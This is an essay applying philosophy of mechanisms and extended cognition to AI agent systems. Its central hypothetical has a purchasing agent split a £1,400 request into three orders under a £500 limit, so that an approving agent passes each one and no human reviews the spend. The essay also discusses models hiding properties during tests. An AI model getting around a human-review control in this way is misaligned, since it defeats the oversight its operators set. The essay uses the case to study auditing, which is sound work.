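# Where the mechanism ends when a model, its scaffold, its memory and other agents jointly produce unsafe behavior

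## Agent systems, mechanisms and the question of where a mechanism ends

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as looking up information, running programs, sending messages or placing orders, and chooses its next step based on the results. Other components give the model its input, carry out what it proposes, keep records between sessions and, in many systems, pass messages to other agents. When such a system does something unsafe, the mechanism responsible may lie entirely inside the model or include some of these other components. Philosophers of science were debating how to draw the boundaries of mechanisms, mostly in biology, before language-model agents existed, and their tools fit this problem fairly well.

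The *model* is the trained neural network alone, which takes a text, its *context*, and produces the next output. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *Memory* is text or files that the system stores and later puts back into a context. An *agent system* is one or more models together with their scaffold, memory, tools and channels to each other.

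### How an agent runs

Suppose an employee asks their company's office-supplies agent to buy £60 of printer toner. The scaffold first builds a context from the company's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, anything in memory about suppliers and past orders, and the employee's request. The model processes this text and produces more text, perhaps a remark about which toner fits the printer and then a structured line that requests the ordering tool and gives a supplier, an item and a price. Nothing is bought until the scaffold extracts that line, checks its format and the agent's permissions, and runs the tool. The supplier's website returns a confirmation, the scaffold adds it to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request.

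Before the session closes, the model's output may also include a note for later, such as "this supplier delivers only on Tuesdays", which the scaffold saves to a file. Next week's session starts with a fresh context, and the scaffold copies the note into it. The file is necessary because the model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, which maps a prompt p to an answer a and leaves the network's parameters unchanged. Unless the model is retrained, anything an agent carries over from last week reaches the model as part of its input. A second agent's output also reaches the model as input, because a scaffold copies it into the model's context.

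*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a gradual series of requests can lead office agents to make unsafe file changes. It defines an agentic system as S = (M, H, E), where M is a model, H is a harness and E is the environment, meaning the files, websites or databases on which actions operate. At turn t of the loop, the environment is in state s<sub>t</sub>. The harness turns that state and the history so far into an observation, and the model returns text and possibly an action request. The harness executes the request if the rules permit it, and the environment moves to s<sub>t+1</sub>. A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including its contexts, outputs, tool calls, messages and changes to memory.

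It is sometimes hard to tell which component of an agent system performed a given task. Some scaffolds call the same model twice, once to draft an answer and once to criticize the draft, a technique known as self-reflection. Van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the scaffold does the reflecting. They also mention agents that failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi but played reasonably well once the scaffold added explicit reasoning and verification steps.

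### Activations, and why auditors look at them

The model turns each piece of the context into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network transforms these lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The numbers in between are called *activations*. Training has fixed the network's parameters, but the activations depend on the context, so changing a note or rewording a request changes them.

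*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out how a network produces its outputs by examining its internals. Van Duijn and colleagues recount the example of a small network that plays the board game Othello and was trained only on sequences of moves, without the board or the rules. Researchers trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the position of the pieces from the network's activations. When they edited the encoded position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The edit matters more than the reading because a network may encode something that it never uses.

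Safety auditors want this kind of access because behavior can mislead them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during a test leaves the same behavioral record as a model that never had it. They think behavioral testing is often adequate for claims about, say, demographic bias, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. For that claim, they want auditors to have evidence from activations too, though they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to provide the missing evidence by itself.

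Some of this already happens. Anthropic published a system card, or safety report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company searched the model's activations for signs that it had detected a test without saying so, then studied whether suppressing those signs changed its behavior. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares audit techniques on models with hidden behaviors, includes a tool that gives an automated auditor a digest of the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts.

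In both cases the activations come from a single model. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves the rest of an agent system largely unexamined. Van Duijn and colleagues sorted the evidence on capacities such as world models and the tracking of other agents' beliefs by whether it came from behavior, from what activations encode, or from interventions on activations. They found some evidence of each kind for models on their own, but for agents studied in interaction they found a little behavioral evidence and almost no evidence from activations or interventions.

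### Mechanisms, parts and outside causes

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that looks for the mechanisms by which a network works, seeks the same kind of explanation that philosophers have long analyzed in biology and neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) defines a mechanism for a phenomenon as consisting of parts whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon.

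A party balloon swells when it is placed next to a radiator. The *phenomenon* is the behavior to be explained, described by its starting and ending conditions. Here, warmth reaches the balloon, and the balloon ends up bigger. The *mechanism* is what happens in between, as the gas molecules speed up and strike the rubber harder, and the rubber stretches. The molecules and the rubber are *parts* of the mechanism, and philosophers call the relation between a part and its mechanism *constitutive relevance*. The radiator is an *outside cause*. It explains why the balloon swelled on this occasion, but it is not part of how a warmed balloon swells, and a hairdryer would have had the same effect. The picture printed on the rubber is not part of the mechanism either, even though it is on the balloon, because it contributes nothing to the swelling.

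The air in the room is harder to classify. It presses on the rubber from outside, and the balloon would swell further in thinner air. We could count the air as part of the mechanism, since it pushes on the skin just as the gas inside does. We could also call it a *standing condition*, something the behavior needs but that did not change when the radiator came on. The air's position outside the skin does not determine which classification is right.

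Craver, Glennan and Povich argue in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that what belongs to a mechanism depends on its relevance to a phenomenon. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone touches its head. That behavior has a mechanism, which runs from the touch through particular neurons and muscles to the movement, but there is no mechanism of the worm as such. Similarly, we can list the parts of a stopped clock only because we first think of it running. The edge of a mechanism often doesn't match the edge of any object. Riverbank erosion, for example, has a mechanism that belongs to no body. How to test for relevance is contested and has its own technical literature.

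So asking for the mechanism of a model or an agent system makes little sense unless one names something that it does.

### The purchasing example

In a variation on the earlier example, the company's purchasing agent may spend at most £500 per order without human review. Its memory holds a note that larger orders get held up. An employee asks for equipment costing £1,400. The scaffold puts the request, the rule and the note into the context, and the model outputs three orders, for £480, £480 and £440. A second agent, the approving agent, checks that each order is under £500 and approves it. The goods arrive, and the company has spent £1,400 on a single request without any human review.

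Each step is hard to object to individually. The note is true, the model proposed orders that were each within the limit, the ordering tool placed them correctly, and the approving agent correctly judged every order it received.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) name this pattern in *Compositional Policy Violations*, where every step passes its own check but the run as a whole breaks the policy that governs it. One of their examples is nearly the same case. A purchasing agent with limits of $100 per purchase and $250 per day makes three purchases of $90 in a day. Each purchase is within its limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. They compare this to the rules on transaction structuring, under which the offense lies in a series of payments rather than in any one of them. They argue that a check confined to one step cannot detect such a violation, however accurate the check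 is, because no single step determines whether the policy has been broken. This argument is logical, so it holds even though their cases are worked illustrations rather than recorded incidents.

The £1,400 case differs from theirs in that a single request became three orders, whereas three $90 purchases could be three unrelated errands. The purchasing agent's model split the request, which is specific evidence for anyone inclined to locate the trouble there. But the note was in the model's context, and without it the model might well have sent one order for £1,400 to a human reviewer.

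The note is also plausible. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without memory from harmless earlier sessions, and found that such memory can lead to unsafe actions on later tasks. In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, a user tells an agent to go ahead without checking during a routine clean-up. The agent records this as a general rule not to ask for confirmation, and in a later simulated task it sends a large payment run to an unverified account.

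### The question and three answers

In the terms set out above, the phenomenon starts with a request for £1,400 under a rule that sends large orders to a person. It ends with £1,400 spent and no person having looked. Between the two lie the computations in the purchasing agent's model, the scaffold that built its context and ran its tools, the stored note, and the approving agent with a model of its own. **Which of these things are parts of the mechanism of the unreviewed spending?**

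The *wide* view borrows from wide computationalism, a position in the philosophy of mind on which a single computation can run partly outside the individual that performs it. The note, the scaffold and the approving agent can therefore be parts of the mechanism, just as the model's activations are. On the *narrow* view, the mechanism ends at the model, and everything else is either input to it, like the warmth from the radiator, or background. On the third view, the boundary depends on which phenomenon is being explained, so the mechanism behind the model splitting the order may differ in extent from the mechanism behind £1,400 going out unreviewed.

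Showing that the outcome depends on the surroundings does not settle which of these views is right. Bisconti and colleagues hold that safety belongs to a model operating through a particular harness in a particular environment, and they observe that a model without write access cannot damage a file. A defender of the narrow view can accept both claims, because an outcome can depend on something outside the mechanism, as the balloon's swelling depended on the radiator.

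The choice affects where an auditor looks. Suppose an auditor has full access to the activations of both models. The auditor may find nothing wrong in the approving agent's model, because its context contained an order for £480 and a limit of £500, and approval was the correct output. The purchasing agent's activations might encode something like an aim of getting around the reviewer, which the auditor could find by inspecting them. But they might equally encode only an aim of getting equipment delivered on time. In that case the auditor passes both models, and the company keeps spending without review until somebody corrects the note, makes the scaffold add up all orders that stem from one request, or lets the approving agent see the original request.

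The opposite mistake is also possible. If the model would split large orders under almost any scaffold, with or without a note about delays, correcting the note fixes one company's purchasing, but other users of the model still have the same problem.

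## The view that a mechanism can extend beyond the model

Wide computationalism began as a reply to an argument about human beings. In the early 1990s many philosophers of psychology were *individualists*. They thought psychology should classify mental states purely by what is physically inside a person, so that two people identical down to the last molecule would be in the same psychological states wherever they happened to be. Individualists often supported this by appeal to the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. Wilson (1994), in *Wide Computationalism*, set out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

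1. Psychology classifies mental states and processes only as computational states and processes.
2. The computational states and processes of an individual depend entirely on that individual's intrinsic physical state.
3. So psychology classifies only states and processes that depend entirely on the individual's intrinsic physical state.

The same reasoning supports the narrow view of AI agents if we replace "the individual" with "the model". If computation explains what the purchasing agent did, and that computation depends entirely on the physical state of its model, the stored note can only be an input.

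Wilson was willing to grant the first premise but thought the second was false. To treat a physical process as a computation, one pairs its physical states with symbols and checks that the changes from state to state follow rules. Nothing in that procedure specifies where the physical states must be. Some could be in a skull and others on a sheet of paper. The second premise looks obvious only to someone who already assumes that the computing system and the individual are the same object, and that is the point in dispute. (Frances Egan and Gabriel Segal, whom Wilson was answering, defended the premise in different ways.)

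Wilson's claim is fairly modest, since he accepted that much computation happens entirely inside individuals. A computing system is *wide* if some of its computation takes place outside the individual, even if most of it doesn't.

### Pencil, paper and a ship's chart

Wilson's everyday example is long multiplication. To multiply 47 by 36, a person will usually work out 47 × 6, write down 282, work out 47 × 30, write 1,410 underneath, and add the two lines to get 1,692. The intermediate results are on the paper, so an account of how the person multiplied is incomplete without them.

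With some effort, a person can multiply two-digit numbers without writing anything down. A language-model agent relies more on outside storage, because its model keeps nothing between calls.

The purchasing example also involves a second agent, and Edwin Hutchins's study of the navigation team on a US Navy ship is a better comparison for that part. The crew work out the ship's position by passing information through instruments, spoken reports, mental arithmetic and charts. *Channels and Substrates* (2026) notes that no single crew member has all the knowledge the task requires. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (2025) describes one step in this process, in which one worker records positional information in a logbook and a teammate interprets the entry and recalibrates the navigational tools.

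Kersten (2016), in *A Mechanistic Account of Wide Computationalism*, counts the team as a wide computing system. The whole team finds the ship's position, and the way its members divide and pass on the work plays the role of a computer's architecture. The approving agent is much like the sailor who reads the logbook. It receives an order for £480 but has no access to the request behind it.

### Why the first version counted too much

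According to Wilson, a physical system runs a program when its physical states correspond to the program's states and each change in one matches a change in the other. Kersten calls this a *causal mapping* account and tests it against six requirements from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini.

| What an account of computation should do | Wilson's version |
|---|---|
| Make it a matter of fact whether a system computes | Succeeds |
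| Explain a system's behavior by the program it runs | Fails |
| Count standard examples, such as digital computers, as computing | Succeeds |
| Exclude things that don't compute, such as galaxies and stomachs | Fails |
| Allow for computations that go wrong | Fails |
| Distinguish between kinds of computing machine | Succeeds |

The most embarrassing result is that galaxies and stomachs count as computing. Meteorologists can simulate weather because its changes of state can also be matched to a program, but a storm isn't computing anything. Explanation raises a related problem, because matching a process to a program describes it in computational terms but doesn't show that running the program produced the behavior.

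For unsafe behavior, the problem with errors matters most. If a system only has to match a program to count as running it, some program will always match what the system did, so no output is ever wrong. The purchasing system's three orders would be the correct output of a program that places three orders.

### Piccinini's conditions and the echolocating bat

Kersten's repair keeps Wilson's point about location and replaces the account of computation underneath it with Piccinini's, which has three conditions.

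- **A functional mechanism.** The system has parts whose organization produces some behavior, and if it fails to perform its function, something in that organization has gone wrong.
- **A computed function.** The system follows at least one rule that takes inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs.
- **Medium-independent vehicles.** A vehicle is whatever carries information through the process, such as a written digit or a pattern of nerve impulses. It is medium-independent if the process responds only to its structure and not to what it is made of. Long multiplication works equally well in ink or chalk.

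A stomach meets the first condition but not the third, because digestion depends on the actual chemistry of the food. The neurons that control horizontal eye movements meet all three. They convert signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position, which is integration in the calculus sense. That system is entirely inside the head, but none of the conditions requires it to be. Piccinini is officially neutral on whether the computing mechanisms of psychology can extend beyond the organism.

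Kersten's main example of an extended mechanism is a bat detecting an object by echolocation. The bat uses differences in the timing and loudness of the returning sound to locate the object horizontally, and the shape of its ear to locate it vertically. Folds of skin and tissue in the ear filter the echo into a range of frequency cues, which the brain processes further.

On Kersten's analysis, the bat's brain, its ear and the sound together form the functional mechanism, since the neural processing alone couldn't detect the object. The function maps acoustic signals to a representation of where objects are. The vehicles are medium-independent because the bat responds to the structure in the sound that carries information about location, rather than to the sound itself. Kersten gives a similar analysis of a blind person exploring a room with a cane that gathers and simplifies information before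 it reaches the hand.

The bat's ear is outside its brain but still part of the bat, so only the sound puts the mechanism partly outside the animal. One could object that the echo is just an input. Kersten replies that the bat produces the sound itself and that the sound actively drives the detection, unlike light that happens to fall on an eye. This is reasonable but not decisive, because an animal can also cause its own inputs, as when a dog digs up a bone and then sees it.

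### The three conditions in the purchasing example

The first condition seems to hold. The company combined a model, a scaffold, a memory file, an ordering tool and an approving agent so that employees could buy things with some control over spending. No part does that job alone, since the model can't place an order without the ordering tool, and the approving agent has nothing to approve until an order arrives.

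The system also computes a function. Its inputs are the employee's request, the spending rule and whatever is in memory, and its output is a set of orders, each approved or held for a person. In the £1,400 case, the output was three approved orders. No single component maps those inputs to that output. The purchasing agent's model proposes orders but doesn't approve them, and the approving agent never receives the request.

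Agent systems meet the third condition more clearly than bats do. The note might start as a pattern of charges on a disk, travel over a network, and end up as activations in the model. It would have the same effect if a clerk kept it on an index card and typed it in each morning. The scaffold, the tools and the models all respond to the pattern of characters, whatever material carries it.

This last condition excludes some things that contributed to the outcome. The van that delivered the equipment is not part of the computation, because a description of a van cannot deliver equipment. But the supplier's website, the bank's payment system and the email server that carried the employee's request all easily meet the condition. Almost everything an agent deals with is text or data, so the condition excludes little here, unlike in biology.

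Kersten (2020), in *Wide Computation*, considers components that meet only some of the conditions. A component may carry medium-independent information without being an integrated part of the mechanism, in which case it could be just an input to a mechanism located elsewhere. A defender of the narrow view would classify the note as such an input. The case for including the note therefore rests mostly on the first condition, and on how closely parts must work together to form one mechanism.

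### One computation or several

One could doubt whether the air around the bat computes anything, but an agent system's scaffold clearly does, because it is an ordinary program on an ordinary computer. Wilson admitted that nobody can identify an organism's program in the way one can identify the program on a disk put into a computer, but one can read a scaffold's code. Both sides can therefore agree that computation goes on outside the model. They can still dispute whether the model and the scaffold carry out one computation together or several that feed into each other, like two calculators with a clerk copying figures from one to the other.

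One argument for a single computation comes from Wilson's account of symbols. In a formal system, an "A" leads to a "B" only if the system has a rule linking them, so the computational role of a symbol depends on the system around it. For example, the model's structured line requesting an order for £480 would just be text in a chat window with no tools attached. It functions as an order because the scaffold has a rule for executing it.

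The agent's loop also alternates between the model and the scaffold, much as a person doing long multiplication alternates between mental arithmetic and writing on paper.

One objection to this view is that the model and the scaffold exchange only text, and engineers can describe, test or replace either one separately. Wilson faced a similar objection because the best computational theories in psychology concern self-contained modules such as early vision. Wilson replied that a self-contained module can still be part of a wider computing system. In an ordinary computer, for example, one can replace a memory chip without touching the processor, even though both work on the same calculation.

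The approving agent is harder to include in the mechanism because it receives one order at a time and would check an order typed by a human in the same way. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) analyzes teams of models using theory that computer scientists developed for networks of cooperating machines. This shows that studying such a team as one system can be useful, whether or not its work counts as one computation.

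The wide view could probably still be right if this argument fails. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* defines an extended mechanism as one whose components lie on both sides of some boundary, and such a mechanism need not compute. The giant water bug, an example in Wilson (2013), *Ten questions concerning extended cognition*, injects its prey with enzymes that digest it from within, then sucks out the liquid, so part of its digestive mechanism is outside its body. If a mechanism can extend beyond an animal without any computation, several separate computations can also be parts of one mechanism. The two agents' computations may count as parts of one mechanism because together they produced the unreviewed spending.

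### Stored notes as part of an agent

Much of the recent writing that applies these ideas to language-model agents is about memory, and it often starts from a 1998 thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps the facts he needs in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people and should count as part of his mind. *Cognitive Workspace* (2025) concludes that engineers should treat external memory as an integral part of a system's cognitive architecture, not as a separate database. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the logs and facts that a harness stores to Otto's notebook. They write that if an agent keeps a map of its environment in a file, its model of the world is a property of the system, and people can inspect it.

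The comparison is arguably stronger for agents than for Otto, because engineers can choose where to put a piece of information. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes recent progress as moving work from the model's internal computation into lasting external structures, and finds that many of the largest gains in reliability involve no change to the underlying model. The company could have trained the warning about delays into the model's parameters instead of saving it to a file. If the model then split the order in the same way, the narrow view would count the trained warning as part of the mechanism but not the saved one, although both did the same job. A defender of the narrow view can accept that result but needs to justify it.

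*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only when the system consults the files. If the model "already knows" the answer and the files go unused, the system is closed again. By that standard, the note did not help produce the split order if the purchasing model would have split it anyway.

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, add a condition about speed. They treat a store as eligible to be part of an agent's working memory if reading it takes very little time compared with one step of reasoning, and as part of it once the agent's loop is built to consult it. In one experiment, a guard checked past actions before each new one, under a fixed time budget for using memory. The agent repeated none of its 12 actions when the store ran inside its own process, but an average of 7.2 when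 each lookup took an extra 110 milliseconds, because no lookup then fitted the budget. The store's speed therefore changed what the agent did, but Khan and Lipizzi concede to the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa that no measurement of how tightly two things are connected can show that one is part of the other. They claim only that a fast store, in a loop that consults it, plays the same role as the context window, which researchers already call working memory.

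Even philosophers who favor extended minds don't count every system that draws on an outside resource as extended. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes "Digital Andy", which the three built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into short passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and pastes them into the model's prompt. They concluded that Digital Andy is not an extended system, although its answers plainly depend on the database and they found it plausible at first sight that the system was extended.

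The note in the purchasing example reaches its model in a similar way, since the scaffold copies it into the context. But agents' notes often begin as the model's own output in an earlier session. If this one did, it would be more like the digits on the multiplier's paper, or the bat's returning call, than like a library that someone else has stocked.

*Extended Computation* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of computation by whose ability is in question. In *extended* computation, one ascribes the ability to a single component, such as a person or a machine, but the mechanism behind it includes things outside that component. In *distributed* computation, one ascribes the ability to the whole group, so the mechanism lies within the thing that has the ability. The parts can be the same in both cases. One might ascribe splitting the order to the purchasing agent's model,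 with the note as an extension. The unreviewed spending, like the ship's navigation, fits the distributed description better, because neither model both ordered and approved the goods. The paper also points out that people can be components of a machine's computation. If a hurried manager had clicked "approve" three times, the wide view could count the manager as part of the mechanism too.

### Whether the wider description is needed

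Wilson thought individualists would do better to grant that wide systems are possible than to deny it. They could accept that a person and their surroundings can be described as one computing system, but insist that a description of the inner part always explains enough. Kersten later developed this into a challenge from simplicity. If both descriptions cover the same events, we should prefer the one that doesn't posit a hybrid of organism and environment, because it is simpler.

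Kersten replies, in the 2020 thesis and a later article, that the two descriptions aren't really equal, because a complete mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that perform a task as well as the task itself. Female crickets, for example, find males by their song, and a tube connecting the female's ears favors frequencies of about 4 to 5 kilohertz. If the song and the tube are parts of the mechanism, an explanation that mentions only the cricket's nervous system is incomplete, and its simplicity is no advantage. Kersten suggests testing whether they are parts by altering the song's frequency or the tube's length. Nobody had done this to test the wide view, though, and philosophers disagree about how much such interventions can show.

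This reply shows that the wide view deserves consideration, but doesn't prove it right in any particular case. The worry about strange hybrids is also weaker for agent systems than for crickets. Companies already build, configure and sell agent systems as units, so anyone who works with these systems accepts that they exist.

### A malfunction, or the system working as organized

Nothing in the purchasing system broke, yet large purchases were supposed to go to a person, and no person looked.

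The system as built involves a person only if the largest order resulting from a request exceeds the £500 limit. The company presumably wanted a person to be involved whenever the total exceeds £500. The two rules are identical for a request that leads to one order, and the system might run for months without any sign of a difference. If a request leads to orders of £480, £480 and £440, the total is £1,400, but the system doesn't involve a person because no single order exceeds £500.

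Kersten takes from Piccinini five questions to ask when a computing system goes wrong: what function the designers intended, whether the system they built computes a different one, whether it malfunctioned, whether someone configured it wrongly, and whether someone used it wrongly. The employee made an ordinary request, and no component failed. The best diagnosis is that the system computes a different function from the intended one, and a configuration that put the note about delays into every context may have made this worse. The system was therefore working as organized and also miscomputing relative to what the company wanted.

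That verdict depends on the company's purposes. If managers had set up the same system to keep large purchases away from their own finance department, the same run would have been a success. An auditor with complete access to the models, scaffold and memory would still need to know the system's purpose before calling the result a malfunction.

Wilson notes in *Ten questions* that an extension of the mind can make someone worse off, though writers on extended minds usually discuss tools that make people more capable. A person with memory loss may come to rely on a careless or malicious helper, and the two together may then do worse than the person would have alone. The experiments by Liang and colleagues, in which memory from harmless sessions led agents to take unsafe actions later, fit this pattern well.

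The model can still be at fault under the wide view. If the purchasing model did aim to get around the reviewer, it would be a part of the mechanism with a fault of its own.

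## The view that the mechanism ends at the model

Frances Egan and Gabriel Segal held that a computation belongs entirely to the individual who performs it. Egan thought this followed from what computation is, while Segal thought it was a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. They were writing about people, but their arguments carry over fairly directly to language models.

### Physical duplicates

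Egan, like Wilson, identified a computation by pairing a system's physical features with symbols. Two systems that perform the same operations on the same symbols perform the same computation. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a person has the same physical features as the original, so Egan concluded that it performs the same computations wherever it is.

A developer can run exact copies of one network on thousands of machines, whereas Egan's duplicates were imaginary. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a neural network as a deterministic function and experiments on it as perfectly reproducible. Two copies given the same context compute the same probabilities for the next piece of text, even if one is running in an office and the other in a laboratory test.

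Wilson replied that the duplication argument shows only that duplicate computing systems compute alike. If part of the system is on paper, as in long multiplication, a copy of the person alone is incomplete. Two copies of the purchasing agent's model behave alike when given the same context, but so do two copies of the whole purchasing system when given the same request, so the argument doesn't favor either boundary.

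### The largest integrated system

Segal granted that a computing system could in principle be anything from a tiny processor in the brain to a creature together with its environment. He set the boundary at the whole creature because he thought it was the largest *integrated* system anyone had found.

Wilson answered with research that seemed to have found larger computational systems, such as Gallistel's work on how ants and bees find their way home. An ant keeps a running estimate of its position relative to the nest by combining its speed with its heading, using the sun as a compass. Wilson counted this as a computation that starts outside the ant. But one could also say the ant has a map in its head and the sun merely provides input, which fits Gallistel's stated aim of understanding learning as something neurons do. Wilson's best response was that animals occasionally correct their maps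 by checking their position against things around them. The wide view can explain these checks and the map in the same computational terms, while the narrow view needs some other account of the checks. This advantage is small, since many good theories take their inputs for granted.

Segal's test gives a mixed result for agents. Far more information passes between the network's layers than between the model and the scaffold, so by that measure the model is more tightly integrated than the agent system. But a model keeps nothing between calls, whereas an ant carries its position estimate in its head from one moment to the next. The scaffold's files hold the agent's record of what it has done so far, so a system that is integrated over time has to include more than the model.

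### Being connected and being a part

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke at the expense of Andy Clark, one of the philosophers behind the example of Otto's notebook. In the joke, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. *Coupling* means close causal interaction, and the mistake they allege, the *coupling-constitution fallacy*, is to infer that a thing is part of a process because the two are coupled. For example, the neurons that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but their release of chemical signals is not part of the contraction.

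In an earlier paper, Adams and Aizawa gave a common-sense account of multiplication on paper, which Wilson had used as an example of a wide computation. People who write down each step don't have to remember where they are, so they use different mental abilities than they would to multiply in their heads. On this account, the paper is a tool and the thinking happens in the head.

Adams and Aizawa think that something is part of a thinking process because of its own nature. They propose that thinking must involve representations that, unlike words and stop signs, don't get their meaning from social convention, and that it consists of particular kinds of causal process. They say the evidence so far suggests that such processes occur only in brains. This proposal matters less for agent systems, because a note can be part of the mechanism of the unreviewed spending without being part of anyone's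 thinking. But their objection about coupling still applies. The note enters every context and affects what the model produces, but this shows only that it is a cause. Similarly, a tight loop between the model and the scaffold doesn't by itself make them parts of one mechanism.

Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* with his own joke. Why did a neuron in the monkey's visual cortex think there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as silly, yet the neuron is part of the system the monkey sees with. Clark argued that parts don't need the abilities of the whole, and that coupling was meant only to explain how an object becomes part of a thinking system, not how the object itself comes to think. He also asked what, other than the way it is connected, could make a suitable part belong to one system rather than another.

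Adams and Maher (a different Adams), in *Cognitive Spread*, agree that the main argument for extended minds doesn't commit the fallacy. They still think it raises a good question about when thinking spreads across a tightly coupled system. They answer that it does so only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what it does with meanings. The purchasing system would probably fail that test, since nothing in it compares the three orders with the original request.

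Clark's point about parts helps explain the case of the approving agent. The agent's model handled every order correctly, but a part can work perfectly in a mechanism that produces a bad result. The muscle example is also less damaging than it looks, because the neurons and the muscle are both part of how a person lifts an arm, even though the neurons aren't part of the muscle.

### Where the spreading would stop

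If a close connection is enough to make something part of a mind, minds might extend almost without limit. Adams and Aizawa object that Clark's conditions would make even a rock part of someone's memory if the person always had it to hand, used it often and trusted it. They add that tools work in so many unrelated ways that no science could cover brains and tools together. String, cameras and DVD players, for example, share no information-processing principles.

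Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) developed the problem of spread in more detail. Clark and David Chalmers gave four reasons for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind: he regularly relies on it, he can consult it easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted its contents in the past. Rupert pointed out that a telephone directory service meets the first three conditions for anyone with a phone. By those conditions, Otto would already have a belief about the phone number of every listed stranger, which is absurd.

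Requiring past acceptance avoids this result, but it privileges Otto's conscious mind, and the extended view was supposed to stop privileging what is inside the person. Clark and Chalmers themselves had doubts about the requirement, because people acquire many ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them. The philosopher William Lycan suggested a weaker condition, that the person must have caused the record to exist. Rupert replied that a single keystroke can create an enormous database.

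Agents make these problems more practical. The supplier's website is easy to consult, and an agent may well accept its prices without checking. If the website counts as part of the agent, the supplier's stock database and the bank might have to count too, and auditing one purchasing agent would mean auditing several companies. Lycan's condition would exclude the website and could include the note, if the note began as the model's own output. But a single tool call can download the supplier's entire catalogue into memory, and then the catalogue would count too.

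The wide view has a reasonable answer to much of this. The unreviewed spending it has to explain has a definite start and end, unlike Otto's mind, which is open-ended. A catalogue entry for garden furniture contributed nothing to the spending, so it isn't part of the mechanism, no matter who downloaded it. The bank is harder to exclude, because there would have been no spending without a payment.

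### Embedded rather than extended

Rupert himself holds that thinking is *embedded*, meaning that it happens inside the thinker but depends heavily, and often in surprising ways, on things outside. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person in the room. You can just look for whatever is alive, instead of comparing everything you see with a detailed memory of your friend's face. The nearly empty room makes the task easier, but it isn't part of your thinking.

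In *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, Wheeler (2013) gives the example of phone numbers he used to memorize and now keeps on a smartphone. Moving them may have freed some of his memory for other things, but that alone doesn't make the phone part of his thinking. Wheeler is inclined to believe that minds can extend, but he still treats the embedded view as the default and puts the burden of proof on his own side.

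Rupert argues that we may need to know about something to understand an event even if it wasn't part of the event. We can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Likewise, an auditor has to read the note to understand why the model split the order, but this doesn't make the note part of the mechanism.

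Rupert also argues that notebooks and memories work too differently for one theory to cover both. In a standard experiment, people memorize a list of married couples, and the experimenter then tells them that everyone has divorced and remarried. They learn the new couples more slowly than the old ones, because the old pairs interfere. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem. Rupert thinks that calling both memory obscures differences that psychologists need to explain.

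This suggests how a follower of Rupert might defend the narrow view, which counts a warning trained into the model as part of the mechanism but not the same warning saved to a file, by saying that the two behave differently. Deleting the file removes the saved warning at once. A trained warning would be mixed in with everything else the model has learned, might affect unrelated requests, and would be copied along with the retrained model. These differences are good reasons to keep the two apart in an audit, but weaker reasons to put one outside the mechanism, because parts of the same mechanism often differ greatly, as a balloon's gas and rubber do.

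Wheeler (2015), in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, describes a later version of Rupert's objection. Notebooks don't have memory if we define it by fine details of human psychology, but if we define it loosely, as storing and retrieving information, it becomes a convenient label for a mixture of things rather than a real scientific category. Wheeler thinks that some detailed categories do have parts outside the head. His example is the philosopher William Bechtel's suggestion that people often do mathematics and formal reasoning by using a neural network in the head, which is good at recognizing patterns, to interact with written symbols outside it. Wheeler treats the network and the symbols as one extended system for manipulating symbols, though Bechtel himself seems to think that the cognitive part stays inside the head. A language-model agent is close to a literal case of such a system, so the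 disagreement between Wheeler and Bechtel applies to it almost unchanged.

Rupert used AI as evidence for the embedded view. He wrote that AI researchers want self-contained units that work in many environments. They build a program that can diagnose any patient, and nobody wants to make the patient part of the system. That is a good reason to leave out the patient, but it doesn't apply to the program's own files, which the program can keep from one patient to the next.

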